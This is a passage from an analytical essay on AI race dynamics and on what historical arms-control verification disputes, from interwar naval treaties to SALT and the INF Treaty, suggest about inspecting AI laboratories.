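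Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near the end. American, German and Soviet physicists published major results on nuclear fission while a bomb still seemed remote, but the Americans began to conceal theirs around 1940, when success looked more likely. By this reasoning, openness about progress would help early in an AI race but be dangerous late in it. Governments' beliefs about the stage of the race matter as much as the actual stage. If they wrongly think that a small lead will decide the outcome, they will take the risks of a decisive race needlessly.

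The article's historical examples are less persuasive than its mathematics. It gives four, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each side knows only its own position | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Positions are public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

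In the missile case, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Moscow had shared its real position. But better information evidently did not stop the build-up, since the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it knew it was ahead.

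### Holding back together

In both models the race happens once, so no competitor can reward another for holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep adjusting their speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. Whether they race, keep pace with safety knowledge, or could do either depends on how dangerous the technology is, how fast safety improves and how much the firms earn along the way. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its internal capabilities until it releases a product.

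The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues seems to come from how competitors use the information. A competitor in a single race uses it to decide how much to skimp on safety, but in a continuing relationship it can also check whether its rival is still holding back. The case for keeping capabilities secret is therefore strongest where rivals cannot reach an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement on superintelligence is within reach because the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, neither side gains by racing while the other holds back, so each races only out of fear that the other will. They reason that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also be dangerous enough to make winning unattractive. Rivals might attack the project, its builders might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it could overthrow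 their own government.

In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need 50 per cent confidence in its rival before holding back. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman defend the low figure by citing the risks of war and loss of control, but a government that thinks it can manage those risks will use a higher one. They describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence and a 20 per cent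 chance that China will build it first, and that would therefore build it. Evidence that lowered its estimate of China building first to below 10 per cent would change the decision. A government that put the danger of losing control at 1 per cent would need far stronger evidence to hold back.

Disclosure could also remove a reason for restraint if it shows a leading country that its lead is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they are uncertain about the technology, neither can count on winning, but certainty might encourage a confident frontrunner to race.

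### Leaders and laggards

The leader in a research race would like its rival to see how far behind it is and give up. Firms in such races sometimes disclose progress to show strength or to drive out cautious competitors, according to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016). A government with a large lead in AI could publish test scores for the same purpose while hiding its methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leading state may refuse even joint work on safety, because that work could help its rival catch up.

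But a laggard may not give up, since a hostile one has less to lose by gambling on a risky technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the laggard avoids such a technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous.

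Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where unsafe choices brought faster progress and a growing risk to the player. Being behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. An important difference from the race models is that the risk fell on the player who took it, not on everyone.

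Emery-Xu and colleagues' own equations support a similar warning. In a fully decisive race with enmity of 0.9, the laggard's safety level never rises above 0.1, however far behind it is. This does no harm in their basic model because such a laggard always loses, and only the winner can cause a disaster. When they allow the loser's tests to cause disasters too, the overall risk rises. That version seems closer to AI, since a developer in second place still trains and releases models.

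The laggard may want to hide its weakness or its progress. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to win concessions. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons by 1990 and avoided a regional race and a severe international response. Hiding weakness can harm everyone if it makes the side that is ahead hurry. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A laggard that is far behind could often make the race safer by admitting it, but it would give up its bluff and might get nothing in return.

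*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the leader has an incentive to offer such a deal if the two are not too close in capability. Sharing any discovery is riskiest for the leader when they are nearly level.

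### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

In a crisis, a government has less time to worry about slow effects such as copying. Jensen and colleagues built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender, each unsure of the other's military strength and resolve, and asked when a state should reveal a secret capability. They describe the model's results in words and apply them to hypothetical confrontations over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, without having anyone play them out.

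Jensen and colleagues find three situations in which revealing a capability makes sense. A much stronger state can reveal one instead of making a military threat, if its rival has underestimated the gap between them. Between equals, a state can reveal one to make a reckless rival more cautious. And a state whose weapons have performed badly in another war can reveal one to repair its reputation, so Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to display more new technology after its setbacks in Ukraine.

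All three depend on the rival noticing the display and drawing the intended conclusion, which is hard to achieve with AI. The other side's sensors can detect a missile test, but a film of software defeating a network could be staged, and a convincing demonstration might require an actual intrusion, which could make the crisis worse. The advice about reckless rivals is also less certain than the rest, because it assumes that a leader who is gambling to avoid a loss will respond sensibly to news that the odds are poor. That leader might instead strike before the new weapon is ready. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly handled revelation could trigger escalation or give the rival time to develop a countermeasure.

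### From models to governments

A formal model can disprove a general claim with one consistent example, as Armstrong and colleagues did with the claim that more information always makes a race safer. Models cannot show which example the United States and China resemble, because nobody has measured the enmity between them or how decisive a lead in AI would be. The advice reverses as those two values change. Researchers can, however, measure how long real leads last.

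The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker who knows the rules. In practice, intelligence passes through large bureaucracies. Jensen and colleagues warn that these bureaucracies tend to inflate threats and that political factions seize on whichever report supports them. The same disclosure might reassure a state's foreign ministry but alarm its general staff.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the losing countries regularly turned to military conflict. Games with human players can reveal moves that the designers had not considered, or show that people under pressure are tempted by options that look irrational on paper. But the designers decide how powerful the AI will be, and the players do not have to live with the wars they start, so we cannot use how often they fight to estimate how often governments would.

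Historical cases involve real stakes but are a biased sample. Jensen and colleagues point out that most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, which leaves an uneven record. Researchers can study South Africa's hidden bombs now that the country has dismantled them, but not programmes that are still secret, so the record probably understates how often concealment works.

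## Negotiations blocked by fear of inspection

Historians can learn from cabinet minutes and intelligence estimates why a government refused inspectors, what it expected them to find, and whether its private reasons matched its public ones, but not what would have happened if the inspectors had come. Coe and Vaynman used such records to test their model's prediction that states fail to agree when inspection would reveal too much. Their cases were the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers during the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990.

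These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they matter in themselves. But Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, not at random. British and American papers are plentiful, but few records of internal Soviet discussions are available, and scholars can read Iraq's records only because an invading army captured them. Officials also sometimes write down the argument most likely to persuade their colleagues, which may not be the one that persuaded the officials themselves.

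### Battleships and empty stores

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. According to papers quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty, which ran the navy, thought inspection clearly unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. It admitted that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but expected to hear quickly of a large one.

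The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Monitoring these forces required judging how fast a state could expand them as well as how large they were. Conscription gave France a supply of skilled mechanics whom its air force could call up in an emergency. British officials reasoned that as long as Germany had men of military age, its general staff would keep planning how to organise them into large units. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian production ended and military production began.

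Inspectors could have helped. After the First World War, the Allies closely supervised Germany's disarmament, and Coe and Vaynman find that both Britain and France thought it worked. Their evidence for the British view is partly indirect. As the supervision wound down in the 1920s, British officials worried that they would no longer know whether Germany was complying. But inspectors in Germany could not have seen the military pilots that Germany secretly trained from the mid-1920s at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. France still wanted inspections as a condition of any agreement on land or air forces.

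Britain refused inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Some were dangerously low, which the Admiralty could accept only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. Cabinet committee minutes from June 1933 record the argument that permanent inspection would show France that this promise was useless.

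Britain was therefore hiding its weakness from a friend as well as from possible enemies. This fits the model only loosely. In the model, inspection harms the host by helping the inspecting state do better in a conflict between them, but France had no plans to fight Britain. The danger was that France would stop relying on Britain and that Germany would benefit from the rift. Secrecy avoided this but left France depending on a guarantee that British ministers doubted they could honour.

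American officials also thought they would lose more from inspectors' visits than they would gain. They especially worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines, then an American colony.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support in the conference transcripts or in British and American internal papers for the alternative explanation that governments agreed on battleships because they wanted to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Negotiators raised the distinction but could not agree on how to draw it, since each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

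The papers leave little doubt that British officials feared inspection, but they are weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that British resistance wrecked the attempts at general disarmament. When the committee met in June 1933, Hitler had been chancellor for nearly five months, and Germany left the disarmament conference in October. France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, an aim Germany would have had reason to reject even if Britain had opened every depot to inspectors.

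### Three inspections or seven

In a top-secret 1951 estimate, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, CIA analysts considered a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count all their armed forces and weapons, including atomic ones, and check each other's figures. They were convinced that Moscow would join in bad faith. In a passage that Coe and Vaynman quote, the analysts observed that more frequent and thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything, but would also reveal more sensitive American information.

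The analysts then tried to work out which side would learn more. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the open United States than the United States knew about it, so the United States stood to gain more from the early stages. Later stages would cover more sensitive matters, where the Soviet Union could gain more. The analysts expected it to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was limited.

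To reduce the danger, the CIA recommended that both countries proceed in step and release the least sensitive information first. Under its plan, inspectors could freely check the numbers, types and sizes of weapons, but not their technical specifications or performance. The plan excluded sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, because American technological superiority depended on them. The CIA accepted that these limits would also reduce what the United States learned about Soviet forces. It also doubted that the plan would work, since it would be extremely difficult to stop Soviet inspectors from learning things early that they were supposed to learn later or never.

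Soviet diplomats described the same problem in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations. They said that until disarmament was complete, a country that let foreign inspectors into its military sites had to fear that others would use what the inspectors learned against it. They proposed increasing inspection in stages as the two sides disarmed.

In the negotiations for a nuclear test ban, this worry became a dispute over numbers. An underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Moscow proposed placing a few automatic seismic stations in earthquake-prone areas. President Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that such stations might help, but that two or three were far too few. He argued that even with more stations, scientists would be unsure what had caused some tremors, so a modest number of inspectors would have to visit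 the sites.

Soviet negotiators accepted that inspections could provide useful extra information, but argued that they should be voluntary. In their view, compulsory visits would collect information unrelated to the ban and so amount to espionage. According to a 1963 American paper that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the main Soviet worry was that access to Soviet territory could help the United States find targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. A lesser worry, according to the paper, was that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control.

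Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and take this as a sign that it did not object to inspections on principle. That seems right, but the example does not show which of the two worries mattered more, because inspectors in Antarctica could neither find Soviet missiles nor challenge the government's authority at home.

By early 1963 the two sides agreed that there would be some inspections and were bargaining over how many.

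| Side | Inspections a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, earlier position | 12 to 20 | Kennedy's letter to Khrushchev |
| United States, reduced position | 8 to 10 | Kennedy's letter to Khrushchev |
| United States, early 1963 | 7 | Daley |
| United States and Britain, April 1963 (reported) | About 4 (30 over seven years) | Newspaper report |
| Soviet Union | 2 or 3 | Kennedy's letter; Daley |

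A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned only a figure of between eight and ten inspections to his Soviet counterpart. Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would raise its own figure in response to this reduction. Moscow had evidently heard a lower number. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Washington instructed its ambassador in April 1963 to explain, if the question arose, that it had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four.

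Kennedy also wrote that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev so much difficulty. He denied that the United States would use them for any other national aim. Even if Khrushchev believed Kennedy, he could not be sure that a later president, or the intelligence officers who briefed the inspectors, would honor that assurance.

*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper article from April 1963, reports that reliable sources believed the offer was thirty inspections over seven years. If they were right, the two sides were little more than one visit a year apart. It seems unlikely that one more visit could have exposed the Soviet nuclear force, or that one fewer could have let Moscow run a secret test programme. The number probably mattered less than what each visit would involve. Daley notes that the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures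 and the wording of the treaty, and Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his offer of two or three inspections.

The treaty signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

### Was it espionage or politics?

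Nancy Gallagher, in her history of nuclear verification, puts more weight on domestic politics. As Daley summarises her argument, both three and seven were political judgements.

An example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the local geology, on whether engineers could build such a cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces they would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out and what a state would risk if caught. Both sides used technical arguments, but they could not determine from the science how much risk to accept.

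Coe and Vaynman reply that such domestic disputes were mostly about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections had revealed nothing beyond whether each side was complying, they argue, the two governments could have accepted as many inspections as the most suspicious faction wanted, which would have ended the dispute. In their view, arms control became politically difficult because each side refused the intrusive monitoring that would have satisfied the other side's hawks.

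This reply is persuasive about hawks who sincerely wanted more evidence, but it does not address those who wanted to continue testing and could ask for a higher standard whenever negotiators met the previous one. Coe and Vaynman's own appendix contains evidence that governments did not always mean what they proposed. The United States sometimes called for inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted the moral high ground.

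In 1984, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a draft chemical weapons treaty to allow unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose access that it could not itself accept. In 1991, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its biodefence programme, according to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. A researcher who saw only the public proposals would conclude that the Soviet Union feared inspection far more than the United States did.

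Both explanations seem necessary to understand the test ban negotiations. The Soviet fear of espionage explains why Moscow would not accept every visit Washington asked for, but it does not explain why Washington asked for seven, or why the two governments could not close such a small gap when both said they wanted a treaty.

### Palaces and bodyguards in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. As the Arms Control Association explains, Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare its programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors considered necessary. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency and UNSCOM, a special UN commission. The Security Council would use their reports to decide whether to lift sanctions on Iraq.

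Foreign intelligence could not do this work alone. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Investigators discovered much of this only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. Daryl Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* that the inspectors nevertheless eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended.

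To confirm that the programmes were over, inspectors needed to enter the places where Iraq would be most likely to hide them. Saddam's palaces were numerous and large enough to conceal serious weapons work, but he also lived in them, so a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. Inspectors also had to visit the buildings of the Special Security Office and question its staff, because its job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But the office was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it carried the same risk of exposing how he was protected.

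Saddam had good reason to be afraid, because the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman draw on, studied captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern.

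Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of guilt, though some intelligence analysts suggested that concern for the regime's security might also explain it. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its programmes so well before that they did not expect to find much, so a failure to find weapons could not have cleared Iraq.

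The inspectors who could have corrected the mistake had left Iraq in 1998. In September 2002, Iraq offered to let them return if they respected its dignity, sovereignty and territorial integrity and if the United Nations applied the same disarmament rules to Israel. *Disarming Iraq*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned that inspection under these terms would fail from the start, and that Saddam had only pretended to meet his obligations from 1991 to 1998. Iraq's record made this suspicion reasonable, but it was wrong about the weapons.

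A different explanation for Saddam's behaviour is that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a Yale student journal, draws on the FBI's interrogations of him after his capture and argues that a wish to deter Iran and other enemies could explain why his claims did not match reality. According to Coe and Vaynman, however, Koblentz found no evidence for the bluff and ample evidence against it.

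The obstruction is consistent with both explanations, since a leader might keep inspectors out of his palaces either to protect himself or to suggest that he was hiding weapons there. The recordings are better evidence, because Saddam and his officials were discussing the inspections among themselves at the time. In the interrogations he was a prisoner explaining a defeat, and deterring Iran was a more dignified motive than fear for his life. Koblentz's account probably better explains the obstruction of the late 1990s, though Saddam may still have welcomed any doubts that his secrecy created in Tehran.

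The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Saddam thought Washington must already know the true state of his weapons programmes. If so, demands for more access would have looked to him like a pretext for spying. American officials did not in fact know, and they took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They point out that after the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group established at modest cost that the weapons were gone. But the group could search freely because Saddam's government had already fallen. Its work shows that sufficient inspection was physically possible, but not that Saddam could have survived it.

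The claim that the war would not have happened is less certain. Iraqi leaders came to believe that compliance would never end sanctions, and Washington wanted Saddam gone for reasons beyond his weapons. Better access in the 1990s might have weakened the case for war, but inspectors were given that access when they returned in November 2002, they found no stockpiles, and the invasion still began in March 2003.

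Secrecy was nonetheless a disaster for Saddam. He kept inspectors away from his bodyguards to avoid being overthrown, but his refusals helped convince his strongest enemy to overthrow him. They drew the suspicion that a secret arsenal would have drawn, though he had no weapons left to hide. In terms of the inspection model, he weighed the risk of opening up against a refusal he wrongly treated as safe. Any government that refuses inspectors has to consider what its rival will do if the rival assumes the worst.

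### Which case is most like an AI laboratory

Inspection would have exposed weaknesses in Britain, whose stores were empty, and in Iraq, whose leader was vulnerable. In 1951, the CIA was mainly protecting a strength, the technology of new weapons. Soviet nuclear forces were also a strength, but knowing their locations would have made them easier to destroy.

The CIA's rule of counting weapons without examining them could have protected American technology. It would not have helped Britain, which needed to keep the count itself secret, or Saddam, whom inspectors could have endangered just by walking through his home. Britain could have solved its problem by filling its stores before opening them to inspectors, but Saddam's problem would have remained because he would always need guards.

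A laboratory that builds commercial AI models and also works for the armed forces most resembles Iraq's Special Security Office, because the people and records that could prove compliance also hold the secrets. An inspector of a cluster that runs both kinds of work would mostly learn about the host's strengths, like the research and manufacturing secrets on the CIA's list. But if the records showed that the armed forces were short of chips, they would expose a weakness, and the host would be in the same position as the Admiralty.

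The test ban is a less useful guide to AI. Monitors could tell from a tremor when and roughly where something had happened, so the two sides could argue over a handful of visits a year. An outside observer gets no comparable signal when a cluster switches from a permitted run to a forbidden one, so inspectors would need access much more often. The limits on battleships are even less useful as a guide, except for the buildings and power supplies of the largest data centres.

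Unlike Saddam, a laboratory can move its military work to a separate site. If the government then keeps inspectors out of that site, it may be protecting intelligence work that the agreement allows. But a rival that has already missed one hidden programme will probably suspect another.

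## Negotiations that found an acceptable way to verify

The United States and the Soviet Union refused most inspections for nearly forty years but still signed agreements limiting their nuclear weapons. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited only things that each side could count from outside the other's territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors in but strictly limited what they could look at.

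### What satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their bombers, missile defences and medium- and long-range missiles at existing levels. It asked for extensive inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union rejected these, although at one stage it proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that built them.

Coe and Vaynman found that Washington did not really want inspections either. A senior official told the historian John Newhouse that the Americans liked the idea no better than the Russians did. Officials worried that inspectors examining re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn about the warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. They decided that inspecting such production plants would harm American interests, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more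 observation. In the inspection model's terms, the least openness that would deter cheating was more than either side could safely allow.

Eight years later, SALT I limited some of the same forces without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites with allowing the United States to drop its demand for inspections. The satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not missiles, and a state can keep a spare missile in a shed, so the negotiators limited silos and missile submarines. A silo is hard to hide because it takes months to build and cannot move.

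Satellites are probably only part of the explanation. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960, before the freeze failed, though the pictures were much better by 1972. The military balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, whereas SALT I allowed it 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles against 1,054 American ones. Coe and Vaynman mention the earlier Soviet disadvantage in a note, but their comparison of the two negotiations cannot separate its effect from that of the satellites.

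SALT I also protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", and not to deliberately conceal its forces in ways that impeded verification. The vague term was useful because the American government did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978, six years after it began using them to check the agreement.

A story from the talks suggests that some Soviet secrecy had little to do with the Americans. In *Cold Dawn*, his 1973 history of the negotiations, Newhouse reports that General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer on the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside. Ogarkov asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, because such matters concerned only the military. The story comes from the American side and may have been embellished. If it is roughly right, Ogarkov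 was protecting the Soviet military's control over what Soviet civilians knew, since the Americans already had the information.

Limiting launchers also let the two sides keep competing in ways satellites could not see. A closed silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. In the oral history *Engineer Memoirs*, an American who helped negotiate the next treaty, SALT II, complained that the two sides were counting launchers while the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile and made them more accurate. The United States was doing the same and had started earlier.

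### Accusing a rival without revealing the source

American intelligence listened to missile flight tests to find out what the missiles could carry. During a test, a missile radios measurements, such as its acceleration and engine performance, to its engineers. Anyone with a suitable receiver in range can record these signals, called telemetry, and analysts can use them to estimate how much the missile weighs and how heavy a load it can lift.

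This work was slow even when the signals were not encrypted. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article hostile to SALT II, notes that the Soviet Union reportedly first tested its SS-19 missile in early 1973. It took American intelligence until early 1975 to estimate the missile's size and lifting power confidently enough to question Moscow about it. Soviet engineers then began to encrypt telemetry on a large scale, and the United States lost its listening stations in Iran because of the 1979 revolution. Satellites could still measure missiles on the ground, and a radar in the Aleutian Islands could track descending warheads, but older stations in Turkey missed some of the data.

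The American delegation to SALT II wanted to ban all encryption. According to *Engineer Memoirs*, it gave way in December 1978 and accepted a Soviet formula that protected only data relevant to the treaty's provisions. Soviet negotiators then rejected the provisions that would have made the data relevant. The negotiator who gives this account opposed the treaty and called the situation a "Catch 22". The final text was stronger than he suggests because it prohibited encryption that impeded verification, although the United States still had to say when encryption had done so.

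Suppose a missile transmits on twenty channels and American stations can read six of them. If Washington complains that four have become unreadable, Moscow learns that the Americans were using those four and that the other sixteen may be safe. If Washington complains in general terms, Moscow can reply that it does not know which data the Americans mean.

A state that accuses another of breaking the rules risks its own secrets, whereas in the inspection model the risk falls on the inspected state. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) studies this problem in nuclear proliferation, where governments often have secret evidence of violations. A draft chapter of their *Secrets in Global Governance* explains the reasoning more fully. Disclosing the evidence can bring "incrimination benefits", such as international pressure on the violator. It can also bring "adaptation costs", because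 the violator may change its communications, arrest an informant or move equipment out of a satellite's view. A government faces a dilemma only if both the benefits and the costs are substantial. It loses little by disclosing the evidence if the violator already knows about the source or lacks the means to evade it.

One of Carnegie and Carson's examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union had broken a promise, and they helped build pressure on it to withdraw the missiles. But the CIA warned in a March 1963 memo that the United States had revealed so much about how its intelligence worked that the Soviet Union would know which mistakes to avoid. Later that month, the agency's director wrote that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence. However, an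 intelligence agency has its own reasons to favour secrecy, and the passages they quote do not show that Soviet forces later hid anything more successfully.

In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept the information to itself, although publicity would have helped to organise pressure on Pakistan. One possible reason for such secrecy is to protect intelligence sources. Carnegie and Carson give another in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, arguing that news of one violation can lead to others, either because states conclude that cheating is common or because they arm themselves against the violator. This risk matters more in a treaty with many members than in one between two superpowers.

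Their remedy for the problem of sources is an international organisation that can examine secret evidence and act on it without releasing it. This could help a government convince a group of other states, but it does not fit a treaty with two members. SALT I set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise complaints in private. This kept the evidence from outsiders, but the only other member was the accused government, which could use the evidence to hide its activities better.

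Washington could keep evidence private more effectively at home, where senators could discuss it without a Soviet audience. In September 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a closed session on Soviet compliance, where it questioned the current and former American members of the commission and two senior intelligence officials.

Later treaties avoided much of the problem by requiring the state that tested a missile to hand over its own data.

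| Agreement | Rule on telemetry |
|---|---|
| SALT I, signed in 1972 | No specific rule, only a general promise not to impede verification through deliberate concealment |
| SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified | Encryption allowed unless it impeded verification |
| START I, signed in 1991 | No encryption, with limited exceptions; recordings handed over after flight tests of long-range missiles |
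| New START, signed in 2010 | Recordings exchanged for an equal number of launches, up to five a year |

Under START I, each government gave its rival telemetry recordings that accurately showed how its missiles performed. A state could therefore complain that a recording was missing without revealing anything about its own receivers. It risked revealing their capabilities only if it suspected that a recording was incomplete, because it might then have to cite its own intercepts as proof.

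New START required the two governments to share less telemetry because it did not limit how much a missile could lift, so neither needed the data to check compliance. They exchanged it mainly to show openness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses confidence-building measures of this general kind, which aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

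### From "anytime, anywhere" to one factory

The INF Treaty covered missiles that satellites could not reliably count. Crews could move the Soviet SS-20 at night on its mobile launcher and hide it. The SS-20 threatened much of Europe, while the American Pershing II threatened the Soviet leadership in Moscow. The missiles' short flight times gave each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, so both sides stood to gain from a ban.

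Washington proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials refused because they expected inspectors to look for the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. As long as they refused, the United States had little need to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories.

Once an agreement seemed likely, the United States had to consider that the proposed inspections would expose its stealth technology, radar and industrial methods to the Soviets. Some people in Washington called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections. William Burns, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that "anywhere, anytime" inspections would have put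 national security at unnecessary risk.

Coe and Vaynman date the American proposal to the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983. But several of the articles they cite on the dispute within Washington are from 1987, shortly before the two governments reached agreement. The United States seems to have examined its own terms seriously only when the Soviet Union might accept them.

Opinion in Moscow moved in the opposite direction. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Oleg Grinevsky, a security adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, argued that inspections would let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted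 him. By April 1987, Gorbachev was proposing highly intrusive INF inspections to the American secretary of state. Gorbachev's chief negotiator later boasted that Moscow would let inspectors into missile factories when Washington wanted to send them only to the gates.

Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but Soviet papers from before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 show officials privately considering inspections of missile production. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that earlier opposition to inspections had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Britain had feared similar exposure in the 1930s. But Soviet leaders decided that the weaknesses would embarrass their generals without giving the United States much advantage in a war. Inspections could also help Gorbachev supervise his own military.

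Coe and Vaynman conclude that both governments came to see the transparency-security trade-off as mild, and that this made the treaty possible. The order of events fits their explanation, but it would also fit if Gorbachev wanted a treaty for economic and political reasons and therefore judged the risks more generously. The best evidence that the Soviet change was not purely political is that the inspections themselves became much less dangerous to both sides.

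### What the inspectors measured

The central difficulty was the missile factory at Votkinsk, which had made the banned SS-20 and would continue to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked much alike from the outside and had the same first stage. American inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but doing so would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. Washington would not have accepted such inspections at its own factories either.

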